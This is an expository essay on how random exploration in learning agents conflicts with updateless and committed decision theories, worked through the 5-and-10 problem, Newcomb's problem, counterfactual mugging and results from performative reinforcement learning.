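# Random exploration and updateless or committed decision making: where they conflict

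## Background: why agents explore and why some decide in advance

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions whose results it cannot know for certain. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This rule assumes the agent already has those probabilities, but an agent that has to learn them from experience may never find out what an action does unless it tries it. Some theories therefore have the agent occasionally act at random, which is called random exploration. Other theories deal with agents whose behaviour somebody else can predict. Such an agent can often do better by choosing a rule in advance and following it, even when another action looks better at the time. These agents are called "updateless" or "committed", depending on what makes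 them keep to the rule.

Both ideas solve real problems, and they pull against each other. The problem that exploration solves is the easier one to state.

### An error that never gets corrected

Suppose an agent that cares only about money has to take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it starts out believing that taking the ten would leave it with nothing. It takes the five and gets five dollars, as it predicted. This doesn't correct its mistake, which is about an action it did not take. If the same choice comes up every day, the agent can keep taking the five forever, predicting the result correctly each time and earning half of what it could.

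Decision theorists call this the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that knows something about itself can reason its way into the bad belief. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version, in which the agent supposes that it will choose the five, recalls that it always chooses the larger sum, and concludes that the five must be the larger sum. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, gives a formal version. The agent has access to its own source code and looks for proofs about what each action would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the five leads to more than taking the ten, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

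If the agent found a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0", it would take the 5, and the sentence would then be true. The first half would be true because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, and the second because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore show that if the sentence is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that a formal system that can show this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So with enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5, and giving it more time to think does not help.

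Probabilities run into similar trouble. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how well the agent expects to do given that it takes the action. The probability of a result B given an action A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, both numbers on the right are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accordingly restricts its formula for the utility of a proposition to propositions with a probability above zero. The restriction is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help the agent, which still has to compare the ten with the five. Any value it assigns to the ten is compatible with everything it has seen.

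A little doubt about its own behaviour would prevent the division by zero, but the agent's estimates may still be silly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects that if it goes right, it will be broken and do badly, so it avoids the right-hand path whatever that path is like.

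Epsilon-exploration goes further by having the agent take each available action at random with a small probability ε, whatever it expects from that action. An exploration step is an occasion on which this random rule, and not the expected-utility calculation, picks the action. The probability of taking the ten therefore never falls to zero and, more importantly, the agent sometimes takes the ten and receives ten dollars. With ε at 1 percent, a thousand rounds should yield about ten such discoveries. Exploration costs little in this case, since an agent that has learned to take the ten still takes the five in only one round out of a hundred, and so averages $9.95 per round.

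Exploration works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that could tell might treat exploration as a separate case and fail to generalize from it. It would then believe that the ten is worth ten dollars when the random rule picks it and nothing when the agent chooses it deliberately, and exploration would never contradict the second belief.

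### Agents that are uncertain about mathematics

If an agent is a deterministic program, then what it will do is a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. By that standard, an agent that knew its own code would know its action before choosing it. Much of the work on exploration and updatelessness therefore uses logical inductors, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced for reasoners that have not had time to work everything out. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. Its probabilities work like prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The traders are programs that run in polynomial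 time, roughly those that stay feasible as their inputs grow. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This requirement forces the market to learn from experience with similar statements. Take the series of claims that the nth digit of π is a 7. For large n, nobody may have computed the digit yet, but if the market kept pricing these claims at 30 cents, a trader could get rich by selling shares in all of them, since only about a tenth are true. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents. The market can learn about a series of decision problems in the same way, from statements about what earlier versions of the agent did and what they got. The guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that may be. Garrabrant and colleagues also state explicitly that their algorithm doesn't make decisions,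 so someone has to add a rule for acting on the prices.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility can keep choosing the worse option. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, described a series of 5-and-10 problems in which the agent on day n takes the five if the market expects more utility given the five than given the ten, and takes the ten otherwise. Utility is the amount taken divided by ten, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. Garrabrant then imagined a trader that begins with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the expected utility of the ten near 0 and that of the five near 0.5. The agent therefore never takes the ten. The trader's bets on the ten are void when the agent doesn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

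In the comments under Garrabrant's post, William_S asked whether it would be enough to make the market assign each action a probability of at least ε, without forcing the agent to act on it. Sam Eisenstat answered that it would not, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten. Eisenstat also noted that this problem can be solved another way, by making the market follow simple logic and assign probability 1 to whatever is already proven. This limits what the example establishes. Exploration is justified in problems where the agent has no proof of what its actions lead to and must generalize from cases.

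A deterministic program can explore using pseudorandomness, which is the output of a computation that follows fixed rules but shows no pattern to anyone without the time to carry it out, like the far digits of π. Garrabrant's version gets this effect from the market. If the market gives either taking the five or taking the ten a probability below ε, the agent takes that action; otherwise it maximizes expected utility. Suppose the agent has settled on the ten. If the price of "the agent takes the five" stays above ε while the agent never does, traders profit by selling, and the price falls. Once it drops below ε, the agent takes the five, and traders who bought at the low price are paid. The price therefore settles around ε, and traders can't predict on which days the agent will take the five. With this rule, the agent converges to taking the ten on all but a fraction ε of occasions.

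However, whether a pseudorandom sequence is predictable depends on the observer's computing power. Even if the agent cannot predict when it will explore, a party with far more computing power can calculate this in advance.

### When others respond to what the agent will do

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the payoff depends on a prediction of what the agent will do, unlike in the 5-and-10 problem. A predictor with an excellent record presents two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. Should the agent take only the opaque box or both?

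Causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it brings about, recommends taking both boxes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both adds $1,000 either way. Schwarz defends this answer in *On Functional Decision Theory*, while granting that people who take one box mostly leave with a million and people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

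A defender of two-boxing can agree that an agent able to commit before the prediction should commit to one-boxing. So causal decision theory, applied before the prediction, recommends that the agent stop following causal decision theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski counts any theory that recommends switching to another as in a sense inconsistent. Philosophers who think a choice can be rational even when the agent would have done better by committing in advance not to make it will reject that standard, and much of the dispute about Newcomb's problem is over whether to accept it.

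Vladimir Nesov constructed a harder case on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this literature appeared. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, has a perfectly honest predictor named Omega toss a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and reports that the coin came up tails. Paying gains the agent nothing, then or later. Yet before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

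½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and being an agent that refuses is worth zero.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but it refuses to pay in this one. It has seen tails, and given tails, paying only makes it $100 poorer. To choose to pay, it has to rate its options by its prior, which is the set of probabilities it held before the observation. A rule that specifies which action to take after each possible observation is called a policy. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, even after an observation that rules out the cases where that policy benefits it. It still uses the observation to recognize that it is in the tails branch, where the policy requires it to pay $100, but it keeps the heads branch in the calculation.

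The example is fanciful, but keeping a secret has the same structure. Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she would like to show it, since Bob will then say 0 and she will lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and each high card costs her a dollar. That policy costs 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob has to say ½ each time and she loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides her low card and loses 25 cents, because the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been high.

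What an updateless agent does depends heavily on its prior. One reader of Nesov's post countered with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 percent. This means that not every updateless agent should pay Omega, and that an agent with a bad prior can faithfully follow a bad policy, though neither point refutes Nesov's argument.

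### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

Wei Dai proposed the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a few months after Nesov's puzzle. The agent is a program S, and its input X contains all its memories and observations. For each possible output Y, the agent considers what would happen if S returned Y on input X, in every possible world that runs S or something equivalent. It then returns the Y with the best overall result, counting even the worlds that X has ruled out. In Dai's version of the mugging, the sides of the coin are swapped, so the agent pays on heads, and it starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends with $100 either way.

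McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out in full. For an input X, the agent gives each possible output Y the score

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all the ways E that the possible worlds might unfold, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the agent were to answer X with Y. It returns the output with the highest score. This is UDT 1.0. Where M comes from is left blank: Dai called it a "mathematical intuition" and listed it as an open problem. A logical inductor looks like a natural candidate, but Garrabrant found that its beliefs don't have the form of a prior that an agent can go back to.

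UDT 1.0 can fail when the agent's best action in one situation depends on what it would do in another. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. It should choose $20 on both sides. But UDT 1.0 evaluates one output at a time. If M assigns a 90 percent probability to the agent choosing $10 on the other side, then choosing $10 here has an expected value of $9, and choosing $20 has an expected value of only $2. The agent chooses $10 on both sides and confirms its own low expectation, much as it did with the five-dollar bill.

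Dai had assumed that picking the best output for each input would add up to the best policy, and revised the theory in 2010 after finding a counterexample. The new version, UDT 1.1, scores whole policies. If f is a function that assigns an output to every input, then in McAllister's notation

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

The agent finds the f with the highest score before it looks at its input, and then does whatever f prescribes for that input. Of the four policies in the coin example, two mismatch and earn nothing, one earns $10 and one earns $20. The forum post *UDT1.01* (2024) compares the versions of the agent in different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing. In UDT 1.0 each player chooses its own move separately, which can leave them stuck in an arrangement that no player can improve alone, while UDT 1.1 chooses all the moves together.

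This repair takes a great deal of computation. With two possible observations at each step, two actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 histories after which the agent must act, and so 2^1023 policies, too many for any agent to search. *UDT1.01* adds that an agent at the start of its life would struggle to judge them, since it knows little and cannot foresee everything it will face.

### Commitment

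An agent with an ordinary decision theory can keep to a plan if it can commit to it in advance. A commitment is a step that binds the agent to a later action or policy, either by removing the alternatives or by penalizing them enough that the agent won't choose them. In Nesov's example, an agent that knew about Omega's game beforehand could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega the $100. After tails, refusing would cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so any ordinary decision theory would recommend paying. But in the puzzle the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, too late to sign anything.

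The timing of the contract relative to Omega's prediction can also matter. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a simulation. An agent that follows causal decision theory will sign the contract if somebody offers it before the scan, because Omega will then simulate an agent that pays. It will decline the same contract after the scan, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin, because signing can no longer affect the simulation. An updateless agent doesn't depend on when the offer comes, because it acts as though it had already made every commitment that its prior would have recommended.

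For a commitment to influence other people, they must also be able to detect it. Alice's resolve to hide her cards saves her money only if Bob knows of it or can work it out. The same is true of an updateless agent and Omega. In both cases, the agent benefits because someone has good reason to expect it to do as it decided, even when it would gain by doing something else.

An agent explores by departing from its chosen action with probability ε, at moments it cannot foresee. If it never did this, it might never learn that the ten dollars are available. But updatelessness and commitment are valuable because the agent does not depart from what it has chosen. It is therefore unclear whether an agent can experiment to learn what its policies are worth and still be relied on by others to follow them.

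## What random actions teach an agent that is being predicted

Exploration solved the 5-and-10 problem because a ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars whatever made the agent take it. But the reason for an action can matter when the agent is being predicted. Garrabrant pointed out that an exploring agent can take any action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the random rule picked it. A predictor may foresee the action in the first case but not in the second. If the payoff depends on the prediction, the same action can then have a different payoff in each case.

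### A reward for being expected to take the five

Garrabrant's example adds a prediction to the 5-and-10 problem. The agent takes a five or a ten and keeps it, and it also receives a bonus that grows with p, the probability a predictor assigns to its taking the five. With a bonus of $20 times p, the payoff is

U = amount taken + 20p.

Garrabrant multiplies p by 100 and then divides the total by 1,000, but the reasoning is the same. The predictor is no more capable than the agent, because p is the probability that the agent's own logical inductor assigns to the statement "the agent takes the five". It reflects the agent's usual behavior, but not which days the agent will explore.

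Suppose the agent explores each action with probability 0.01, so if it usually takes one bill, it takes the other on one day in a hundred. Once the predictor has learned which bill the agent usually takes, the payoffs are as follows.

| Agent's habit | p | Payoff on a day it takes the five | Payoff on a day it takes the ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the five | 0.99 | $24.80 | $29.80 | $24.85 |
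| Taking the ten | 0.01 | $5.20 | $10.20 | $10.15 |

Taking the five every day earns more than twice as much as taking the ten every day, but the agent won't keep doing it. Suppose it starts out taking the five, for $24.80 a day. When the random rule makes it take the ten, the predictor doesn't foresee this, so the bonus stays at $19.80 and the agent gets $29.80. It learns that the ten pays $5 more and starts taking the ten every day. The predictor notices the new habit, and the bonus shrinks to 20 cents. The agent now gets $10.20 on an ordinary day. When it explores the five, the predictor doesn't foresee that either, so the bonus stays at 20 cents and the agent gets $5.20. The ten still looks $5 better, so the agent never returns to taking the five.

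The agent's income has fallen by more than half. It can look up p, which has dropped from high to low, and this drop accounts for the whole loss, so the agent doesn't attribute any of the loss to the ten.

For each action a, the agent is estimating

E[U | it takes a] = a + 20p,

where p is the same number whichever action it considers. The bonus cancels out of the comparison and leaves the $5 difference between the bills. What the agent needed was the value of a habit. If it takes the five with probability q and the predictor knows this, then p equals q, and the average payoff is

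V(q) = 5q + 10(1 − q) + 20q = 10 + 15q.

Each percentage point added to q costs the agent 5 cents in smaller bills and earns it 20 cents in bonus. Exploring for a day doesn't change q, so the agent won't learn about this tradeoff from any number of exploration steps.

Garrabrant's agent reaches this result even though it follows evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In that problem the agent doesn't know what the predictor expects, so its choice is evidence about the prediction. Here the agent knows p. Its action on a given day depends on a habit it already knows about and on pseudorandomness that neither it nor the predictor can foresee, so the action gives no further evidence about the prediction. This resembles the "tickle defence" in philosophy, the argument that an evidential agent with enough self-knowledge will choose as causal decision theory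 recommends.

### When the predictor can see exploration coming

*Predictable Exploration* (Demski, 2017) points out that epsilon-exploration tells an agent what would happen if it took an action unpredictably, when it may need to know what would happen if it took the action predictably. Sometimes the unpredictable case is the relevant one. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The player who wins if they differ does well to be unpredictable. A reader of Demski's post described exploration as cutting every link it can between the agent and whatever might predict it. This is useful in matching pennies, but it also cuts the links through which a predictor or a partner could have rewarded the agent.

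How badly exploration misleads the agent therefore depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose the predictor has enough computing power to work out the agent's pseudorandom sequence. Then p is 1 on every day the agent takes the five, for whatever reason, and 0 on every day it takes the ten. An exploratory five pays $25, an exploratory ten pays $10, and the agent learns to take the five. Garrabrant describes a more powerful predictor in the same way, as rewarding exploration into the five and punishing exploration into the ten. (The post then has the agent converging to the ten, which looks like a slip, since these payoffs favour the five.)

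The two habits are still worth exactly $24.85 and $10.15 on average. Foresight changes only what the agent can learn from a single random action.

Exploration can teach the agent to take the five even if the predictor foresees only some of its actions. Suppose the predictor works out the agent's action in advance on a fraction f of days and relies on the agent's habit on the rest. Taking the five then raises the expected bonus by 20f dollars and costs $5, so the agent learns to take the five if f is above one quarter. With Garrabrant's multiplier of 100, the threshold would be 5 percent. Below the threshold the agent learns to take the ten, even though taking the five is the better habit at every value of f.

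An environment can predict an agent perfectly if it runs the agent's own program, including the part that decides when to experiment. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies learners that keep testing hypotheses about what to choose and reject those that overestimate the rewards. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of ½ and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the certain ½, and pays 0 otherwise. An agent that normally takes the ½ can't get 1 by trying the other option once, because on that occasion its program has chosen the other option. That option therefore pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it, even as a test, and the agent learns to take the ½.

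Predictors weaker than the agent are the harder case. One example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can out-compute the predictor. According to the forum post *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, exploration fails in this problem because the predictor can't tell when the agent is exploring.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

A causal decision theorist can reply that nothing has gone wrong. On any given day the predictor has fixed p before the agent acts, and the ten pays $5 more at every value of p. The exploration steps are a well-run experiment, like a drug trial that assigns patients to the drug or a placebo by coin toss. The random rule is independent of the prediction, so it compares the two actions with everything else held equal. The agent's income is low because of what the predictor expects of it, and taking the five today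 can't change that.

This is right about a single day, but over many days it depends on how the predictor calculates p. Suppose p is the share of fives among the agent's last 100 choices. Taking the five today then costs $5 and raises p by 0.01 on each of the next 100 days, which brings in 100 × $0.20 = $20. This effect is causal, so a causal decision theorist who cares about the next 100 days should take the five. Garrabrant's agent overlooks it because it considers only the current day's payoff. If the agent cares about its later income, it is making a mistake by the defender's own standard.

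If the predictor reads the agent's code instead, no single choice affects later predictions and the defence holds every day. But the agent then averages $10.15 a day, while an agent with different code would average $24.85. As with commitment in Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory would recommend paying up to $14.70 a day for a rewrite before the predictor read the code. Exploration doesn't help the agent decide whether to buy the rewrite. To learn what the rewrite is worth from experience, the agent would have to compare its income under one habit with its income under another.

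### What a learner can settle on

Reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards by trial and error, share this problem with logical inductors. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) found it in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues let it also depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

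The motivating case is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style it has picked and treat the car the same either way, so the experiment may well favour careful driving. But if the company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut these cars off. The experiment couldn't detect this effect because drivers didn't know when the car would be careful.

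In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor expects one-boxing with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to it. One-boxing pays 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise; two-boxing pays 15 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 5 otherwise. Two-boxing is therefore better by 5 under any fixed policy, just as the ten was better by $5 at any fixed p. But an agent that always one-boxes gets 10 a round, while one that always two-boxes gets 5. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor instead predicted the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent couldn't randomize unpredictably, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process. They think their version fits AI better, because a program can at least act pseudorandomly while others read its action probabilities from its source code.

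Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate each action's value and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate when it does, the policy it converges to is what philosophers call ratifiable. This means that every action the policy ever takes has the highest expected payoff, given that the agent is following that policy. Otherwise some other action would be better under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the agent would switch.

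One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent that everyone expects to one-box could get 15 by taking both boxes. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to two-box every time. So if the learner settles on any policy, it will be two-boxing, which yields half as much as one-boxing.

The accuracy requirement matters here, and exploration meets it. If the estimates need to be accurate only for actions the learner keeps taking, the condition weakens to requiring that the actions the policy takes be equally good, even if those it avoids are better. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this weaker condition. An agent that stops exploring early can therefore one-box forever without finding out about the 15. Stopping early is not a remedy, though, because it can also leave an agent taking the five-dollar bill forever in the original 5-and-10 problem.

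Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. Sometimes this condition selects the best policy. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits in the city it predicts. If escaping is worth 10 and dying 0, a traveller who always chooses the same city gets 0, while one who chooses each city half the time gets 5 on average. The even split is the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

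### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in the policy make only small changes in the environment, but the learner may be unable to reach it. An epsilon-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except when it explores, can't converge in Death in Damascus because it always favours one city heavily, while the only ratifiable policy gives both cities equal probability.

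Softmax learners choose more smoothly, giving each action a probability that rises with its estimated value. A "temperature" setting controls how strongly they prefer the best action. Bell and colleagues tested learners that lowered this temperature at different speeds on a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, which makes it best to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for most speeds, and 510,000 trials for each speed near a point where the results changed sharply. Learners that lowered the temperature slowly enough reliably found the best policy. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even split. A softmax learner that gets close to that split tends to move away again, and they proved that its policy almost surely never converges.

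Bell and colleagues also suspect, but haven't proved, that learners don't settle in a rock-paper-scissors game where a win scores 1, a loss scores −10, and the opponent chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. In five runs, an epsilon-greedy learner with ε at 0.01 kept switching its favourite action, staying longer with each new one. Five softmax runs didn't settle either.

An agent can even benefit from not settling on one action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, consider a learner that values each action at the average of all its past payoffs. Suppose it has been one-boxing for a long time and getting about 10 a round. When it occasionally two-boxes at random, it gets 15, which eventually lifts the average for two-boxing above 10. The agent then two-boxes deliberately, the predictor responds, and two-boxing pays only 5. After a round or two, the average falls back below 10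 and the agent returns to one-boxing. One deliberate round at 5 roughly cancels one random round at 15, so an agent that rarely explores one-boxes nearly all the time.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the policy never converges. Another of their results rules out a lasting mixture, such as one-boxing on 70 percent of rounds. If exploration fades to zero and the share of rounds spent on each action converges, then every action whose share doesn't shrink to zero must give the same reward when the agent always takes it. Here, always one-boxing gives 10 and always two-boxing gives 5. The result still allows the share of one-boxing to approach 100 percent.

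This advantage is fragile. A learner that has been two-boxing for a long time gets nothing when it tries one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing. Garrabrant's agent can't benefit at all, because it knows the current p and compares both actions at that p. The averaging learner, which is less informed, does better only because it mixes payments from times when the predictor expected different things, which confounds its comparison.

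### Learning what a policy is worth

Later work on "performative" reinforcement learning separates the policy an agent is likely to settle on from the one it should want. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) call a policy stable if it is the best response to the environment it produces, which is close to ratifiability. A policy is optimal if it does best once the environment's response to it is counted. In their simplest example, an agent takes action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise. The reward is ½ − kθ for *a* and ½ + kθ for *b*, where k is a small positive number. Action *b* is better whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy is to take *b* every time, for a reward of ½. The optimal policy takes *a* a quarter of the time, which raises the reward for *b* and brings the average reward to ½ + k/8.

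Mandal and colleagues analysed repeated retraining, in which a learner deploys a policy, observes how the environment has changed, finds the best policy for that environment as if it were fixed, and starts again. They proved that retraining leads to a stable policy if the environment doesn't react too strongly and the learner adds a penalty that smooths its choices. A newer paper, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), lets the learner draw its policy at random for each episode. Some form of stability is then achievable even if the environment reacts abruptly. But this is still the kind of stability that gives up the bonus. Mandal compares the learner with alternative policies in the environments that the learner's own policies produced, which ignores how the environment would have responded to each alternative. By that test, an agent playing Garrabrant's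 game falls short by $5 times its probability of taking the five, and only an agent that always takes the ten is fully stable.

An agent can avoid this by scoring whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores each candidate policy by its value under the least favourable hypothesis the agent allows, then picks the policy with the highest score. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. One-boxing is the better policy there if the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent, and the agent one-boxed whenever it was. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so their experiment supports choosing between policies but doesn't show how an agent could learn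 what the policies are worth.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to that. Their algorithm tries pairs of slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves in the direction of higher reward. In Garrabrant's game, an agent doing this would find that raising q from 0.01 to 0.02 increases its average income by 15 cents, and it would keep raising q until it took the five as often as its exploration rule allowed.

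Chen and Huang proved that their algorithm, which adds a bonus for acting randomly, finds an optimal policy in a reasonable amount of time if the bonus is large compared with the environment's reaction to the policy. In Garrabrant's game the reaction is so strong that a bonus large enough to satisfy their formula would make it best to take the five only slightly more than half the time. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. Simple hill-climbing would work in this game without the bonus, because V(q) rises steadily with q. But the agent would have to keep each new habit until the predictor had noticed it, because one day's experiment would again show only that the ten pays $5 more.

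## Counterfactual mugging: the reward falls where the agent does not act

In Garrabrant's bonus game, the agent takes a bill every day and receives any bonus with it. If the predictor could foresee exploration, the agent learned the better habit. Counterfactual mugging is harder because the cost and the reward never come in the same round. Omega asks for $100 on tails and gives the $10,000 on heads, where the agent has no decision to make.

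Suppose the agent plays every day and Omega tosses a fresh coin each time. (Omega could also keep reusing one old toss, which raises separate questions.) Since an exploring agent pays only some of the time, Omega also needs a rule for such agents. Let the reward be proportional, so that an agent that pays on tails with probability p receives $10,000 × p on heads, on average. Before the toss, a round is then worth

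½ × 10,000p − ½ × 100p = 4,950p dollars.

### What the agent learns on tails

An agent starts out paying and explores refusal with probability 0.01. On tails, it always records −$100 when it pays and $0 when the random rule makes it refuse. It therefore switches to refusing, and from then on pays only when the random rule makes it. Once Omega has adjusted to the switch, the average reward on heads drops from $9,900 to $100, and the agent's average income from $4,900.50 a round to $49.50.

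More rounds don't help, because although the agent can see that heads has become less profitable, it took no action on heads that it could attribute the drop to. When it explores paying again, it loses another $100 and gets nothing in return.

The theorem of Bell and colleagues covers this case because their model lets the reward in one state depend on what the policy would do in another. The model can treat tails as a state with two actions and heads as a state with one. On tails, refusing beats paying by $100 under every policy, so refusal is the only ratifiable policy and the only one their learners can settle on. Averaging could keep a learner one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it can't make an agent pay here if the agent considers only the current round, since the payoffs on tails are the same whatever Omega expects.

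An agent that cares about later rounds may have an ordinary causal reason to pay. According to LessWrong's entry on the puzzle, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, argued that in repeated play an agent should pay to improve its chance of getting the $10,000 next time. Suppose Omega sets p to the share of its last 100 requests that the agent granted. Paying once then raises p by 0.01 for the next 100 requests. About 100 heads will come up over that period, each worth $100 more, so the agent gets back roughly $10,000 for its $100. As in the bonus game, this works only if the predictor relies on the agent's record rather than its code.

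### The price of exploring refusal

If an agent that already pays explores refusal at a rate of 0.01, p falls from 1 to 0.99. This costs the agent 0.01 × $4,950 = $49.50 a round, compared with 5 cents in the plain 5-and-10 problem.

The $49.50 is the $50 in rewards the agent loses on heads minus the 50 cents in payments it saves on tails. The agent's records for tails show only the saving. The agent actually refuses about once in 200 rounds, and those records show each refusal as $100 kept, though it loses the agent $10,000 in rewards on average.

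These figures depend on the reward being proportional to p. If Omega paid the full $10,000 to any agent more likely than not to pay, exploring refusal at this rate would earn the agent an average of 50 cents more a round. If Omega paid only agents that were certain to pay, an agent exploring at the same rate would never receive the reward, and would lose an average of $49.50 a round instead of making $4,950.

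### Choosing before the coin lands

*Predictable Exploration* proposed that agents explore in a way others can foresee. In the mugging, this works only if the agent also makes its random choice early enough. The agent could choose randomly between "pay" and "refuse" after seeing tails, or it could choose at the start of the round, before the toss, and be bound by that choice if tails comes up. In either case, Omega may or may not be able to foresee the choice. The table gives the average payoff that the agent records for each option.

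| When the random rule picks | Omega foresees the pick | Recorded for paying | Recorded for refusing | The agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Yes | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Before the toss | No | 5,000p − $50 | 5,000p | Refuse |
| After seeing tails | Yes | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| After seeing tails | No | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

When the rule picks before the toss, the agent credits the pick with the result of the whole round, whether the coin lands heads or tails. If Omega foresees the pick, "pay" earns $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, for an average gain of $4,950, while "refuse" earns nothing either way. If Omega knows only the agent's usual behaviour, heads earns $10,000 × p whatever the rule picked. This adds $5,000p to both averages, but paying still costs $100 on tails, so refusing looks $50 better on average.

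When the random rule picks an action after tails, the agent compares the two results on tails, −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Omega's foresight doesn't change either result. On heads, a sufficiently powerful Omega can still work out what the rule would have picked on tails, and pay $10,000 or nothing accordingly. The agent neither paid nor refused in that round, so it credits the money to neither action.

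When the rule picks matters more than how much Omega foresees. Suppose the rule picks before the toss, and Omega foresees only a fraction f of the picks and relies on the agent's habit for the rest. Choosing "pay" raises the reward by $5,000f a round on average and costs $50 on average, so the agent learns to pay if f is above 1 percent. If the rule picks after tails, the agent learns to refuse even when f is 100 percent.

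Even in the favourable case, the agent may need many rounds to learn to pay. On average, half of the rounds in which it tries paying come up tails, and it loses money in those. If it normally refuses and tries paying 1 percent of the time, it tries about three times in 300 rounds, and there is a one in eight chance that all three come up tails.

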